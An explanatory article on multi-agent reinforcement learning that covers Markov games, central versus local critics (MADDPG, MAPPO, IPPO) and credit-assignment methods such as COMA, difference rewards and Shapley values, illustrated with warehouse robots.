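# Reinforcement learning for assembling and improving teams of cooperating agents

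## What it means to train a team by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a learner by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that scored well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends the method to several learners in a shared environment. Its best-known successes came in games such as Go, poker and StarCraft, and researchers also use it in robotics and autonomous driving. More recently, they have begun to train teams of large language models in the same way.

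One example of a team is a dozen wheeled warehouse robots that fetch goods from the shelves and carry them to packing stations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) lists such fleets among the very large problems that cooperative methods have solved.

### One robot learning alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that receives observations and takes actions, such as a warehouse robot. The robot's observation is what its sensors report at a given moment, such as the two metres of floor ahead and the charge left in the battery. The state is the full condition of the warehouse, which the robot may observe only in part. The robot's policy (π in formulas) is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, so learning means adjusting the network's parameters. After each step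 the environment returns a reward, such as 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise.

The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with the distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight reason to take the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, so a robot rewarded only on delivery would have no reason to set off.

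Most algorithms rely on an estimate of the action-value function, Q(s, a). This is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning the agent keeps such estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between a slightly better informed estimate and the old one. Once the estimates are good, the agent picks the action with the highest Q.

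Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the expected return and E an average over the states and actions that the agent meets. In words: make each action more probable in proportion to how well it turns out. The simplest version puts the return from a complete episode in place of Q, which is correct on average but very noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise with a second network. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate V(s) of future reward, and the update then weights each action by r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive when the step went better than the critic predicted. (GRPO, common in language-model training, uses the average of a group of sampled answers in place of a critic.) The critic has no part in choosing actions, so the finished robot can leave it behind. Much of multi-agent learning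 depends on that fact.

### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game. As Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it, a Markov game consists of

- a set of N agents, with N greater than 1;
- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and every joint action (one action per agent);
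- a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i;
- a discount factor γ.

At each step, all the agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent collects its own reward. Both the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, so each agent's return depends on every agent's policy. An agent's best policy is therefore defined only once the others' policies are specified. The usual substitute for a best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. With finitely many states and actions, at least one equilibrium always exists, but there may be several, and some may be much worse than others.

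If all the reward functions are identical, the game is a common-payoff task. This is the natural model for one company's warehouse, where the whole fleet receives a reward of 1 for each order packed. The definition above assumes that every agent observes the full state, which real robots cannot do. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, removes that assumption. It has a single reward R(s, a) for the joint action a, a set of possible observations for each agent, and a rule for how likely each observation is. It is therefore the common-payoff case of a partially observed Markov game. A solution is one policy per agent, and each policy maps that agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. A robot that passed a blocked aisle a minute ago should remember it, and Amato notes that policies which use only the latest observation can be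 arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

Suppose two delivery firms share the floor and each rewards its robots only for its own parcels. Neither firm wants a traffic jam, but each wants its robots through the aisle first. This is a mixed-motive, or general-sum, task, which places no restriction on how the agents' rewards relate. The best joint outcome is always a Nash equilibrium in a common-payoff task, but it may not be in a mixed-motive one. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive tasks in which each agent's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off. Between common-payoff and mixed-motive tasks are arrangements such as the cooperative settings Zhang and colleagues describe, in which each agent has a private reward but the team tries to maximise the average.

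### Three difficulties

The first trouble a learner meets in company is non-stationarity, the shift in its apparent environment caused by the other agents' learning. Put robot 1 at one end of a narrow aisle and robot 2 at the other. From robot 1's side, the probability of reaching state s′ after action a₁ is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s)

with the sum running over every action a₂ open to robot 2. (Murphy gives the general form, with a product over all the other agents.) The warehouse itself, P, stays the same. But π₂ sits inside the formula and changes with every update. Suppose robot 2 gives way nine times in ten, so that entering the aisle works 90 per cent of the time. If robot 2 later learns to push ahead half the time, the same move from the same spot works only 50 per cent of the time, and robot 1's old estimate of Q is wrong although nothing in the building has moved.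 The convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply.

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result. Suppose robot 3 brings the last item of an order while robot 7 spins in a corner, and both receive a reward of 1. A plain policy-gradient update then makes robot 7 slightly more likely to spin. This error averages out over enough episodes, because orders get packed just as often when robot 7 does something else. But the larger the team, the more episodes it takes to distinguish one member's effect from everyone else's.

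Partial observation makes the search for good policies far larger. Amato gives a way to count the possible policies. An agent with two actions and two possible observations can meet 7 different observation histories in three steps, and a policy must fix an action for each, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps they have 2⁶², about 4.6 billion billion. Smarter algorithms avoid listing them all, but finding the best solution to a finite Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means in essence that the effort grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. For a single agent that observes the full state, the effort grows only polynomially.

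The difficulties also make each other worse. When the team's reward drops, robot 1's own record doesn't show whether its last move was bad, another robot has changed its policy, or something went wrong two aisles away.

### Who has which information, and when

Algorithms differ most in how much each agent may know about the others, both during training and afterwards. Fully central control is one extreme, with a single controller that collects every observation and issues every action. The team is then one large agent, so any single-agent method applies, and non-stationarity disappears because there is only one learner. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Twelve robots with five moves each have 5¹², or about 244 million, joint actions at every step. Choosing moves one robot at a time, with each choice taking the earlier ones into account, reduces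 this to 60 options, but central control still requires fast and reliable communication throughout the job. AlphaStar, a StarCraft system, used one central agent in this way to direct a whole army.

Independent learning is the other extreme. Each robot runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and treats the other robots as part of its environment. This approach is simple, scales well, and is the only option when the robots must learn on the job with no central training phase. But it is fully exposed to non-stationarity, because the other robots change their behavior as they learn, and independent Q-learning may never converge. Even correct values can fail to coordinate a team. When two robots meet head-on, they can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each robot's own estimates then rate left and right equally, so one robot may choose left and the other right.

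Centralised training with decentralised execution is the compromise and, by Amato's account, the most common choice. The learning algorithm may use everything during training (all observations, all actions, even the true state), but the finished policies must run on local observations alone. Economists studying team decisions in the 1950s, before reinforcement learning was applied to teams, had the same idea of planning for the group as a whole and then giving each member its part. In the actor-critic version, only the critic receives the joint information, as in MADDPG, the best-known early example. Such training usually needs a simulator, which is easy to get for video games and robots but much harder for many other applications.

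More information in training does not always help, and the evidence for centralised training is weaker than its popularity suggests. Amato cites a result by Peshkin and colleagues from 2000 that if all the agents update at the same time on the same episodes, their separate policy gradients add up to exactly the gradient of the joint policy, and learning reaches a local optimum. Later comparisons found that central critics often perform about as well as independent ones, and sometimes worse. The distinction between centralised and independent training is also unclear, because many methods called "independent" rely on synchronised updates or on one network that all the agents share.

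### Improving a team and composing one

A Dec-POMDP starts from a fixed list of agents, so training within it improves the members of an existing team. The twelve robots, for example, learn to yield, queue, and stop crowding the same packing station.

The manager who plans the night shift instead has to decide how many robots to send out, which of them pick and which carry, and which robots receive position reports from which others. These choices of members, roles and links make up the team composition. The number of options again grows quickly. Assigning twelve robots to three jobs allows 3¹² = 531,441 arrangements.

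Reinforcement learning can also be used to choose the team, if the choice is treated as an action and the team's later performance as its reward. A separate manager agent may make the choice, or the members may decide among themselves. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the members decide, in a Markov game where each agent learns independently from its own observations and reward.

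The two jobs sometimes overlap. Some methods let each agent pick a new role every few steps, which can reasonably be counted as either recomposing the team or one more skill of a fixed team. The distinction is still useful for interpreting experiments. If a fleet of robots packs more orders after training, the robots may have improved or somebody may have picked a better line-up, and an experiment that changes both at once can't separate the two effects.

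### When the agents are language models

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in steps. It reads some text, writes a message or uses a tool such as a web search or a program, reads the result, and continues. Many well-known teams of such agents do not use reinforcement learning. Amato points out that in systems like AutoGen and MetaGPT, people set the pattern of interaction by hand and the agents do not learn from a reward.

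When researchers do train the team, the Dec-POMDP applies fairly directly. In the version Amato describes, an agent's observation is its prompt, one action is a complete response, the time limit is the maximum number of turns, and all the agents share a reward. Treating a whole response as one action, rather than each word, is like telling a robot to go to aisle nine instead of steering its wheels.

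A warehouse robot chooses among five moves, while the messages a language-model agent can write are practically unlimited. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists further differences. An observation may be a transcript of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), or another agent's summary of one. Agents run in parallel for hours, and the slowest can hold up the rest. An agent can also call up other agents as one of its actions, so the policy decides the size of the team. A Dec-POMDP has a fixed list of agents, so Zhang replaces that list with one that changes over time and adds actions for starting and dismissing agents. The policy then composes the team step by step during the task.

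Credit assignment gets harder as a result. If a model starts a helper and the task succeeds, the record doesn't show how the task would have gone without the helper. Zhang argues that ordinary training runs can reveal the value of such a decision only if they include both choices from the same starting point, or under strong assumptions. A policy that sometimes doesn't start the helper at that point would provide the missing comparison. The main obstacle is compute, because each comparison requires another long run by a whole team of models.

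## MADDPG and the central critic

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) and COMA, which appeared at about the same time, are the two algorithms that made central critics popular. MADDPG uses centralised training with decentralised execution, and gives each agent its own critic, which receives the observations and actions of the whole team. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. According to Amato, few researchers still use MADDPG itself, because newer methods often perform better, but its central critic has spread widely.

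### How the algorithm works

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent actor-critic method for continuous actions such as a wheel speed. The policy μᵢ of agent i is deterministic, so the same observation oᵢ always produces the same action. Agent i also has its own critic, Qᵢ(x, a), where x contains all the agents' observations, plus any further state information the simulator can supply, and a contains all their actions. In the warehouse, robot 1's critic would take twelve sets of sensor readings and twelve wheel speeds, and output an estimate of robot 1's return.

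Training repeats four steps.

1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise added so that it also tries other actions. The algorithm stores all the observations, actions and rewards, together with the observations that follow, in a replay buffer of up to a million entries.
2. After every 100 new entries, the algorithm draws a random batch of old ones and computes a target value for each: y = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, a′). Here x′ contains the next observations and a′ the actions that all the agents' policies would choose there. The algorithm then adjusts the critic to shrink the average of (Qᵢ(x, a) − y)².
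3. It adjusts the actor in the direction ∇J = E[∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a)/∂aᵢ], with agent i's own action set to what its policy now chooses.
4. It moves the target networks a little. These are slow copies of the critics and actors, which supply Q′ᵢ and a′ in the second step. Each update takes them 1 per cent of the way towards the current networks. Without them, every correction to the critic would also shift the target that it is supposed to match.

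Lowe and colleagues set γ to 0.95. If the reward is 0 and the target critic's estimate for the next step is 10, then y is 9.5, and a critic that outputs 8 is 1.5 too low. The actor's update uses the slope of the critic. If robot 1 drives at 0.6 metres per second and its critic predicts a slightly higher return at 0.7, the update changes the policy network so that the same observation produces a slightly higher speed.

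### Why the critic receives every action

In the narrow aisle of the previous section, robot 1's chance of getting through depended on robot 2's policy, so it changed whenever robot 2 learned. With robot 2's action as a further input, the policies drop out:

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, π₁, π₂) = P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

Suppose the buffer contains an old step in which robot 1 entered, robot 2 gave way and both got through. That record is still accurate after robot 2 learns to push ahead, because it includes robot 2's action. An independent learner would have stored only that robot 1 entered and got through. In its old records this happens nine times in ten, a success rate that no longer holds. Independent learners therefore can't safely reuse old experience, and deep Q-learning and DDPG both depend on that reuse.

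Only the environment's response to a joint action becomes stationary. The critic's target still moves, because the return depends on the later actions of other agents, which are still learning. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The dependence on later actions also explains why MADDPG needs access to every agent's policy in training, because the target y includes each agent's next action.

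Because each agent has its own critic, the agents' rewards can conflict. In the warehouse that two delivery firms share, each robot's critic learns from the parcels of that robot's firm. The critics all have the same inputs, but their outputs can differ. COMA has a single critic for the whole team, so it needs a common reward.

### The variance argument

Lowe and colleagues support their design with a small worked example of how plain policy gradients fail in teams. N agents each choose 0 or 1, once. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, which starts at 0.5. The team's reward R is 1 if everyone chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. After a single attempt, agent i's estimate of the gradient is

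R × [aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ)]

At θᵢ = 0.5, this equals 2 if all the agents chose 1, and 0 otherwise, because R is then 0. (The published proof omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The true gradient is positive, since choosing 1 more often always raises the expected reward. The gradient estimate from a single attempt therefore points in the right direction with probability 0.5 to the power N, which is 1/4 for two agents and 1/1024 for ten.

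The other 1,023 attempts produce no step at all, rather than a step in the wrong direction. As the team grows, the variance of the estimate falls, but its average falls faster. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation drops from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten.

In the paper's main text, Lowe and colleagues state the result for a different reward, for which it is false. The printed reward is 1 whenever all the actions are equal, so a team that unanimously chooses 0 also succeeds. The expected reward is then the product of all the θᵢ plus the product of all the (1 − θᵢ). When every θᵢ is 0.5, the gradients of the two products cancel, so the true gradient is exactly zero and there is no correct direction for a step to take. Partway through the proof in the appendix, they switch to the reward for all 1s, for which the result holds.

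"Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments", which introduced MADDPG, concludes that a central critic reduces variance because it takes the other agents' choices as inputs, so they no longer look like noise. This is convincing for the critic's own learning, but later work disagrees that the benefit carries over to the policy updates.

### The 2017 experiments

The tests used a two-dimensional world of moving discs and fixed landmarks, with small two-layer policy networks. The main baseline was DDPG with a separate learner for each agent. It differs from MADDPG mainly in that each critic receives only local information.

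In the communication task, a speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can't move, and a listener can move but doesn't know the target. After 25,000 episodes with MADDPG, the listener reached the target 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent with independent DDPG and between 13.6 and 24.8 per cent with four other single-agent methods. The DDPG speaker sent the same message whatever the target was, and the listener learned to ignore it and go to the middle of the three landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the gradient was inconsistent, because both agents lose reward when the speaker sends the right message but the listener goes the wrong way.

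In the deception task, cooperating agents know which landmark is the target, and an adversary has to guess it from their movements. The agents do best if they spread out and cover every landmark. With two landmarks and MADDPG on both sides, the agents reached the target in 94.4 per cent of episodes and the adversary reached it in 39.2 per cent. The adversary's rate fell to 16.4 per cent when it was trained with DDPG instead. With four landmarks and DDPG on both sides, the adversary reached the target more often than the agents did (35.8 against 18.4 per cent).

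For predator and prey, Lowe and colleagues stress that MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey only 10.3 times. That comparison changes both sides at once. The full results, for prey 30 per cent faster than the predators, are more informative:

| Catches per episode | DDPG prey | MADDPG prey |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG predators | 16.1 | 11.0 |
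| DDPG predators | 9.4 | 10.3 |

The central critic improved the predators a great deal against the weaker prey, but added less than one catch against MADDPG prey. These figures come from only three training runs.

The gain was also uneven when agents had to spread over several landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG cut collisions from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode. With six, it cut them only from 1.585 to 1.366, and the average distance to the landmarks stayed practically the same. In a secret-message task with two possible messages, a listener trained with MADDPG decoded the message with 96.5 per cent accuracy, while an eavesdropper also trained with MADDPG reached 52.1 per cent, close to chance.

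The experiments are good evidence that DDPG can succeed with a central critic where it fails without one. They are weaker evidence that no independent learning method can solve these tasks, since a later one solved the communication task.

### Inferred policies and policy ensembles

MADDPG needs to know every agent's policy, which is easy in a simulator but harder elsewhere. Lowe and colleagues therefore tried a version in which agent i learns its own model of every other agent j's policy. Agent i trains the model to assign high probability to the actions j took, with a small bonus for spreading probability across actions, and the model's predictions replace j's true next actions in the target y. In the communication task, this version matched the original's success rate without learning much more slowly, although the speaker's model of the listener remained fairly inaccurate. Agent i still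 has to receive the other agents' observations and actions.

In a competitive task, an agent can learn a policy that beats its current opponent but fails when that opponent's behaviour changes. Policy ensembles address this by having each agent train K sub-policies and play a randomly chosen one in each episode, so its opponents can't specialise against any single policy. Each sub-policy has its own replay buffer, and the objective is the average return over all K.

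Ensembles of K = 2 or 3 policies usually beat single policies. In the deception task, the adversary spent 4.25 time steps per episode at the target when both sides used single policies. Giving the adversary an ensemble raised this to 5.55, and giving the agents one too lowered it to 4.44. In keep-away, where the adversary can push agents off the target, an ensemble for the agents lowered the adversary's time there only from 7.94 steps to 7.74. Ensembles require training K times as many policies.

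### Critics for larger teams

Each agent has its own critic, whose input grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the total size of the critics' first layers grows with the square of that number. Lowe and colleagues suggested a critic that considers only nearby agents, but did not build one.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) tested this idea in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. Their critic takes input from only the k nearest agents, ordered by distance. The algorithm still has to compare every pair of positions to find the neighbours, but subtracting coordinates takes far less computation than multiplying large matrices. On the landmark-covering task with three to nine agents and two neighbours each, the smaller critic led to at least as much reward as the full one. Its advantage was greatest with five agents and shrank in larger teams, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder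 expect the full critic to perform better once the neighbours are too small a part of the team. Physical distance is also a poor measure of an agent's importance when a far-off agent matters most, such as a robot at the other end of the warehouse that holds the last item of an order.

An attention critic learns which agents matter. In *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018), each agent's critic combines that agent's own observation and action with a weighted sum over the others:

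Qᵢ = f(own information, Σ αⱼvⱼ)

The vector vⱼ summarises what agent j observed and did. The weight αⱼ is large when j is relevant to i at that moment, according to a learned comparison. The sum has the same dimension however many agents there are. On a treasure-collecting task, the attention critic beat a MADDPG-style critic with the same underlying learning algorithm by 17 per cent with four agents, 98 with eight and 208 with twelve.

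The selection itself may not have produced those gains. A version with equal weights for all agents did about as well on that task, and even DDPG, with no information about the other agents, did surprisingly well. Selection did matter in another task, where each of four blind rovers depends on messages from one particular tower. The equal-weight version did poorly there, while the learned weights concentrated on the right tower without any instruction to do so.

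Iqbal and Sha also criticise how MADDPG updates its actors. The update takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, so an agent may learn to coordinate with what its teammates used to do. Their method instead generates these actions with the current policies, as does FACMAC, a later extension of MADDPG.

### MAPPO and independent PPO

The methods that displaced MADDPG are simpler in one respect, as they have no long-term replay buffer. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move a policy. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let A be the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. PPO maximises

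min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a successful action that had probability 0.5 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6. In a team, smaller steps should also mean less non-stationarity.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic central information, while independent PPO (IPPO) gives it only the agent's local observation. In both, agents of the same kind usually share one policy network and one critic network. Both are methods for common-payoff tasks, so unlike MADDPG, they don't provide for conflicting rewards.

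IPPO came out well ahead in an early comparison on StarCraft battles in which each unit is an agent. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) also found that IPPO's performance collapsed without clipping, and that lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. About four months later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested a carefully tuned MAPPO, and most of IPPO's lead disappeared.

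| Test | Source | MAPPO (central critic) | IPPO (local critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft "corridor", % won | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 0 | 80 |
| StarCraft "corridor", % won | Yu and colleagues | 100 | 98.4 |
| StarCraft "6h vs 8z", % won | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 9 | 60 |
| StarCraft "6h vs 8z", % won | Yu and colleagues | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30, % won | Yu and colleagues | 93.8 | 69.5 |
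| Hanabi, 2 players, average score | Yu and colleagues | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| Hanabi, 5 players, average score | Yu and colleagues | 23.04 | 20.75 |

On "corridor", MAPPO went from winning no games to winning all of them with the same kind of critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had taken their MAPPO figures from another group's implementation. Training details clearly mattered more there than the choice between a central and a local critic. Yu and colleagues recommend rescaling the critic's targets, reusing each batch of data at most ten times on hard tasks, keeping ε below 0.2 and collecting large batches.

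The choice of input to the central critic also mattered. Concatenating all the agents' observations, as MADDPG does, worked badly on maps with many units. The simulator's summary of the battle worked better but left out details such as which moves a particular unit could make. The best inputs combined that summary with the agent's own observation.

Yu and colleagues also returned to three of MADDPG's cooperative tasks and tuned MADDPG as thoroughly as their own methods. MAPPO beat it on the communication task. IPPO matched or beat the centralised methods it was tested against, even though the speaker and listener shared no networks on the communication task. Every independent learner had failed on that task in 2017, so much of that failure must have come from the algorithms of the time.

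### When a central critic helps

Lyu and colleagues compared central and local critics with everything else held the same. They proved that once the critics have converged, both kinds give the policies the same gradient on average. A converged local critic equals the central one averaged over what the teammates might have observed and done. The policy has to act without that information, so its update must average over it with either critic.

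Their illustration is the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions and share the payoff:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 picks at random, agent 1's average payoff is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, for A and 3.7 for C. A local critic learns these averages, so agent 1 learns to favour C. A central critic soon learns that the payoff is 11 when both agents choose A. But agent 1's policy can't make its choice depend on agent 2's, so over many samples the value used to update A still averages −6.3. In 50 runs of each method, agents trained with either kind of critic ended up both choosing C, for a payoff of 5. A single controller that chose both actions reached the payoff of 11 in every run.

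The second theorem contradicts the claim about variance. With converged critics, the policy gradient from a central critic is at least as noisy as the one from local critics. The difference can be large, as in the example of Lowe and colleagues, where the agents are rewarded only if they all choose 1. A converged local critic assigns choosing 1 a value of 0.5 to the power N − 1, the chance that all the other agents choose 1, and assigns choosing 0 a value of zero. Each agent that chooses 1 then gets a small update in the right direction, so the team's step is right unless all the agents choose 0. With ten agents, it is right 1,023 times in 1,024. A converged central critic reproduces the reward itself, so its step is right once in 1,024, the same as with no critic.

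The proofs assume that the critics have converged, which is hard for a local critic to achieve when rewards are rare. With ten agents, the reward arrives about once in a thousand attempts, and a local critic needs many successes to estimate its tiny average, which shifts as the teammates learn. The central critic can learn the value of "all ten chose 1" from very few successes. Central critics therefore tend to be more accurate, but local critics give steadier updates. The proofs also assume stochastic policies and data from the current policies, which fits MAPPO better than MADDPG, whose actors follow the slope of the critic and learn from old data.

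In experiments on a wide range of tasks, Lyu and colleagues mostly found little difference between central and local critics. Where they differed, local critics tended to do better. In one task, two agents must listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and then open the other door together. Agents with a central critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door. The central critic also fell behind local critics in a pursuit task when the researchers enlarged the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

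Many implementations give the critic the true state of the simulator instead of the agents' histories. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can bias the policy gradient without limit when agents observe only part of the state. In the tiger task, for example, the tiger is either on the left or on the right, so a critic based only on the state has two values. Listening changes neither value, so the critic gives no credit for it, even though an agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times is in a much better position than one that has heard nothing. Giving the critic both the histories and the state removes the bias but increases variance, and it usually works well in practice. In many popular benchmarks, agents can observe so much of the state that the error rarely shows.

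Central information helps most clearly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic there receives the agent's observation plus the agent's own cards, which is close to the recommended combination. MAPPO's lead over IPPO grows from zero with two players to more than two points with five.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Neither MAPPO nor IPPO wins consistently in recent benchmarks. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, both did well in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three. The paper's explanation is that a central critic's usefulness depends on what the agents can observe and what extra state information training provides. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) reports a much larger gap, in favour of the central critic, on a task where agents redistribute resources across a network of service centres and try to serve all of them evenly.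 After 30,000 episodes, MAPPO's average return was −5.68 and IPPO's was −17.81. This is only one application, and the gap is unusually large compared with the earlier results.

MADDPG now appears mostly as a baseline or a starting point for extensions, as in the work on nearest neighbours. Amato still calls MAPPO the most widely used method with a central critic in the September 2026 revision of his introduction. The standard benchmarks may not be representative, though. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested well-known methods on other fully cooperative tasks, some with image observations, and found that many methods considered state of the art for their results on StarCraft and simulated football can do worse than standard baselines on these tasks. For a new task with a good simulator, it makes sense to run both MAPPO and IPPO.

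## Dividing a team's reward among its members

In a common-payoff task, every agent receives the same reward however much it contributed. A central critic such as MADDPG's doesn't change this, because it predicts the team's return, not what each member added to it. Several methods try to give each agent a separate score for its contribution.

The following example helps to compare them. Robots A and B pick goods in the same narrow aisle, where only one robot can work at a time. Robot C carries picked goods to the packing stations. Let v be the number of orders that a group of robots completes in an hour:

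- v(A) = v(B) = v(A, B) = 4, because a picker without a carrier has to do its own driving, and a second picker adds nothing;
- v(C) = 0, because C can't pick;
- v(A, C) = v(B, C) = v(A, B, C) = 10.

### What a shared score teaches

If B idles while A and C work, B still receives 10, like the robot that earned a reward while spinning in a corner. Such errors average out slowly. If the contributions of twelve robots vary independently and by equal amounts, each robot accounts for a twelfth of the variation in the team's score. Detecting the effect of a change in one robot's behaviour therefore takes roughly twelve times as many episodes as it would with a score for that robot alone.

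*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that giving every agent the full team reward amounts to splitting it equally, because dividing the reward by the number of agents doesn't change which policy is best. An idle robot in a team of three therefore in effect gets credit for a third of the orders.

A shared score can also make an agent idle. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shooter. The weaker player's shots then have worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Using a single central controller to direct both agents did not prevent this problem in their experiments.

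### Difference rewards and COMA

A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if agent i had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay the same, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as standing still. Agent i can't influence the second term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

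With idling as the default, A's difference reward is 10 − v(B, C) = 0. B's is also 0, and C's is 10 − v(A, B) = 6. C therefore learns to carry. While B is working, A learns nothing about whether to work, and if work carries even a small penalty, such as for battery use, A learns to stop. One picker should stop, but if both learn to stop in the same update, the team's output falls to zero, and each then has a difference reward of 10 for going back to work.

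Difference rewards require a simulator that can replay the same moment once for every agent, with that agent's action replaced by a default. The default action is also hard to choose. If the default is to stand still, a robot in an aisle may block it, and its difference reward then includes credit for not being an obstacle. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) considers this problem for continuous actions and links the accuracy of an agent's credit to how well the critic has learned the value of the default action.

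COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) removes the need for both the replay and the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use a central critic to estimate what would have happened, and average over everything the agent might have done instead:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, each weighted by its probability under the agent's own policy, given its history hᵢ. Suppose that A and B are working and C works half the time. The critic's estimate is 10 if C works and 4 if it idles, so the baseline is 7. C receives +3 for working and −3 for idling. A receives 0 either way. But in an episode where B idles and C works, the team earns 10 if A works and nothing if A idles. If A's policy also works half the time, A then receives +5 for working, so it learns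 to work from the episodes in which B idles.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent i's possible actions, so one pass through the network produces every action value used in the formula. A critic with one output for every joint action would be impractically large.

COMA's baseline removes noise that comes from the other agents without changing what the team learns on average. Foerster and colleagues prove that the baseline's expected contribution to the policy gradient is zero, because it doesn't depend on the action agent i actually took.

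### The Shapley value

Difference rewards consider only the removal of an agent from the full team. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, considers every group that the agent could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i, and n is the number of agents. The factorials count the orders in which the agents could arrive one at a time. If each agent gets credit for the increase in v when it arrives, its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

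| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

The credits always add up to the team's total reward, which is 10 here. Agents that contribute equally receive equal credit, and an agent that never adds anything receives zero.

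As a training reward, this division encourages A to work even when B has the aisle covered. If A idles, B's Shapley value is 7 and C's is 3. If A works, its reward rises from 0 to 3, mostly at B's expense, although the team completes no more orders. An agent's Shapley value, unlike its difference reward, can therefore rise without any benefit to the team.

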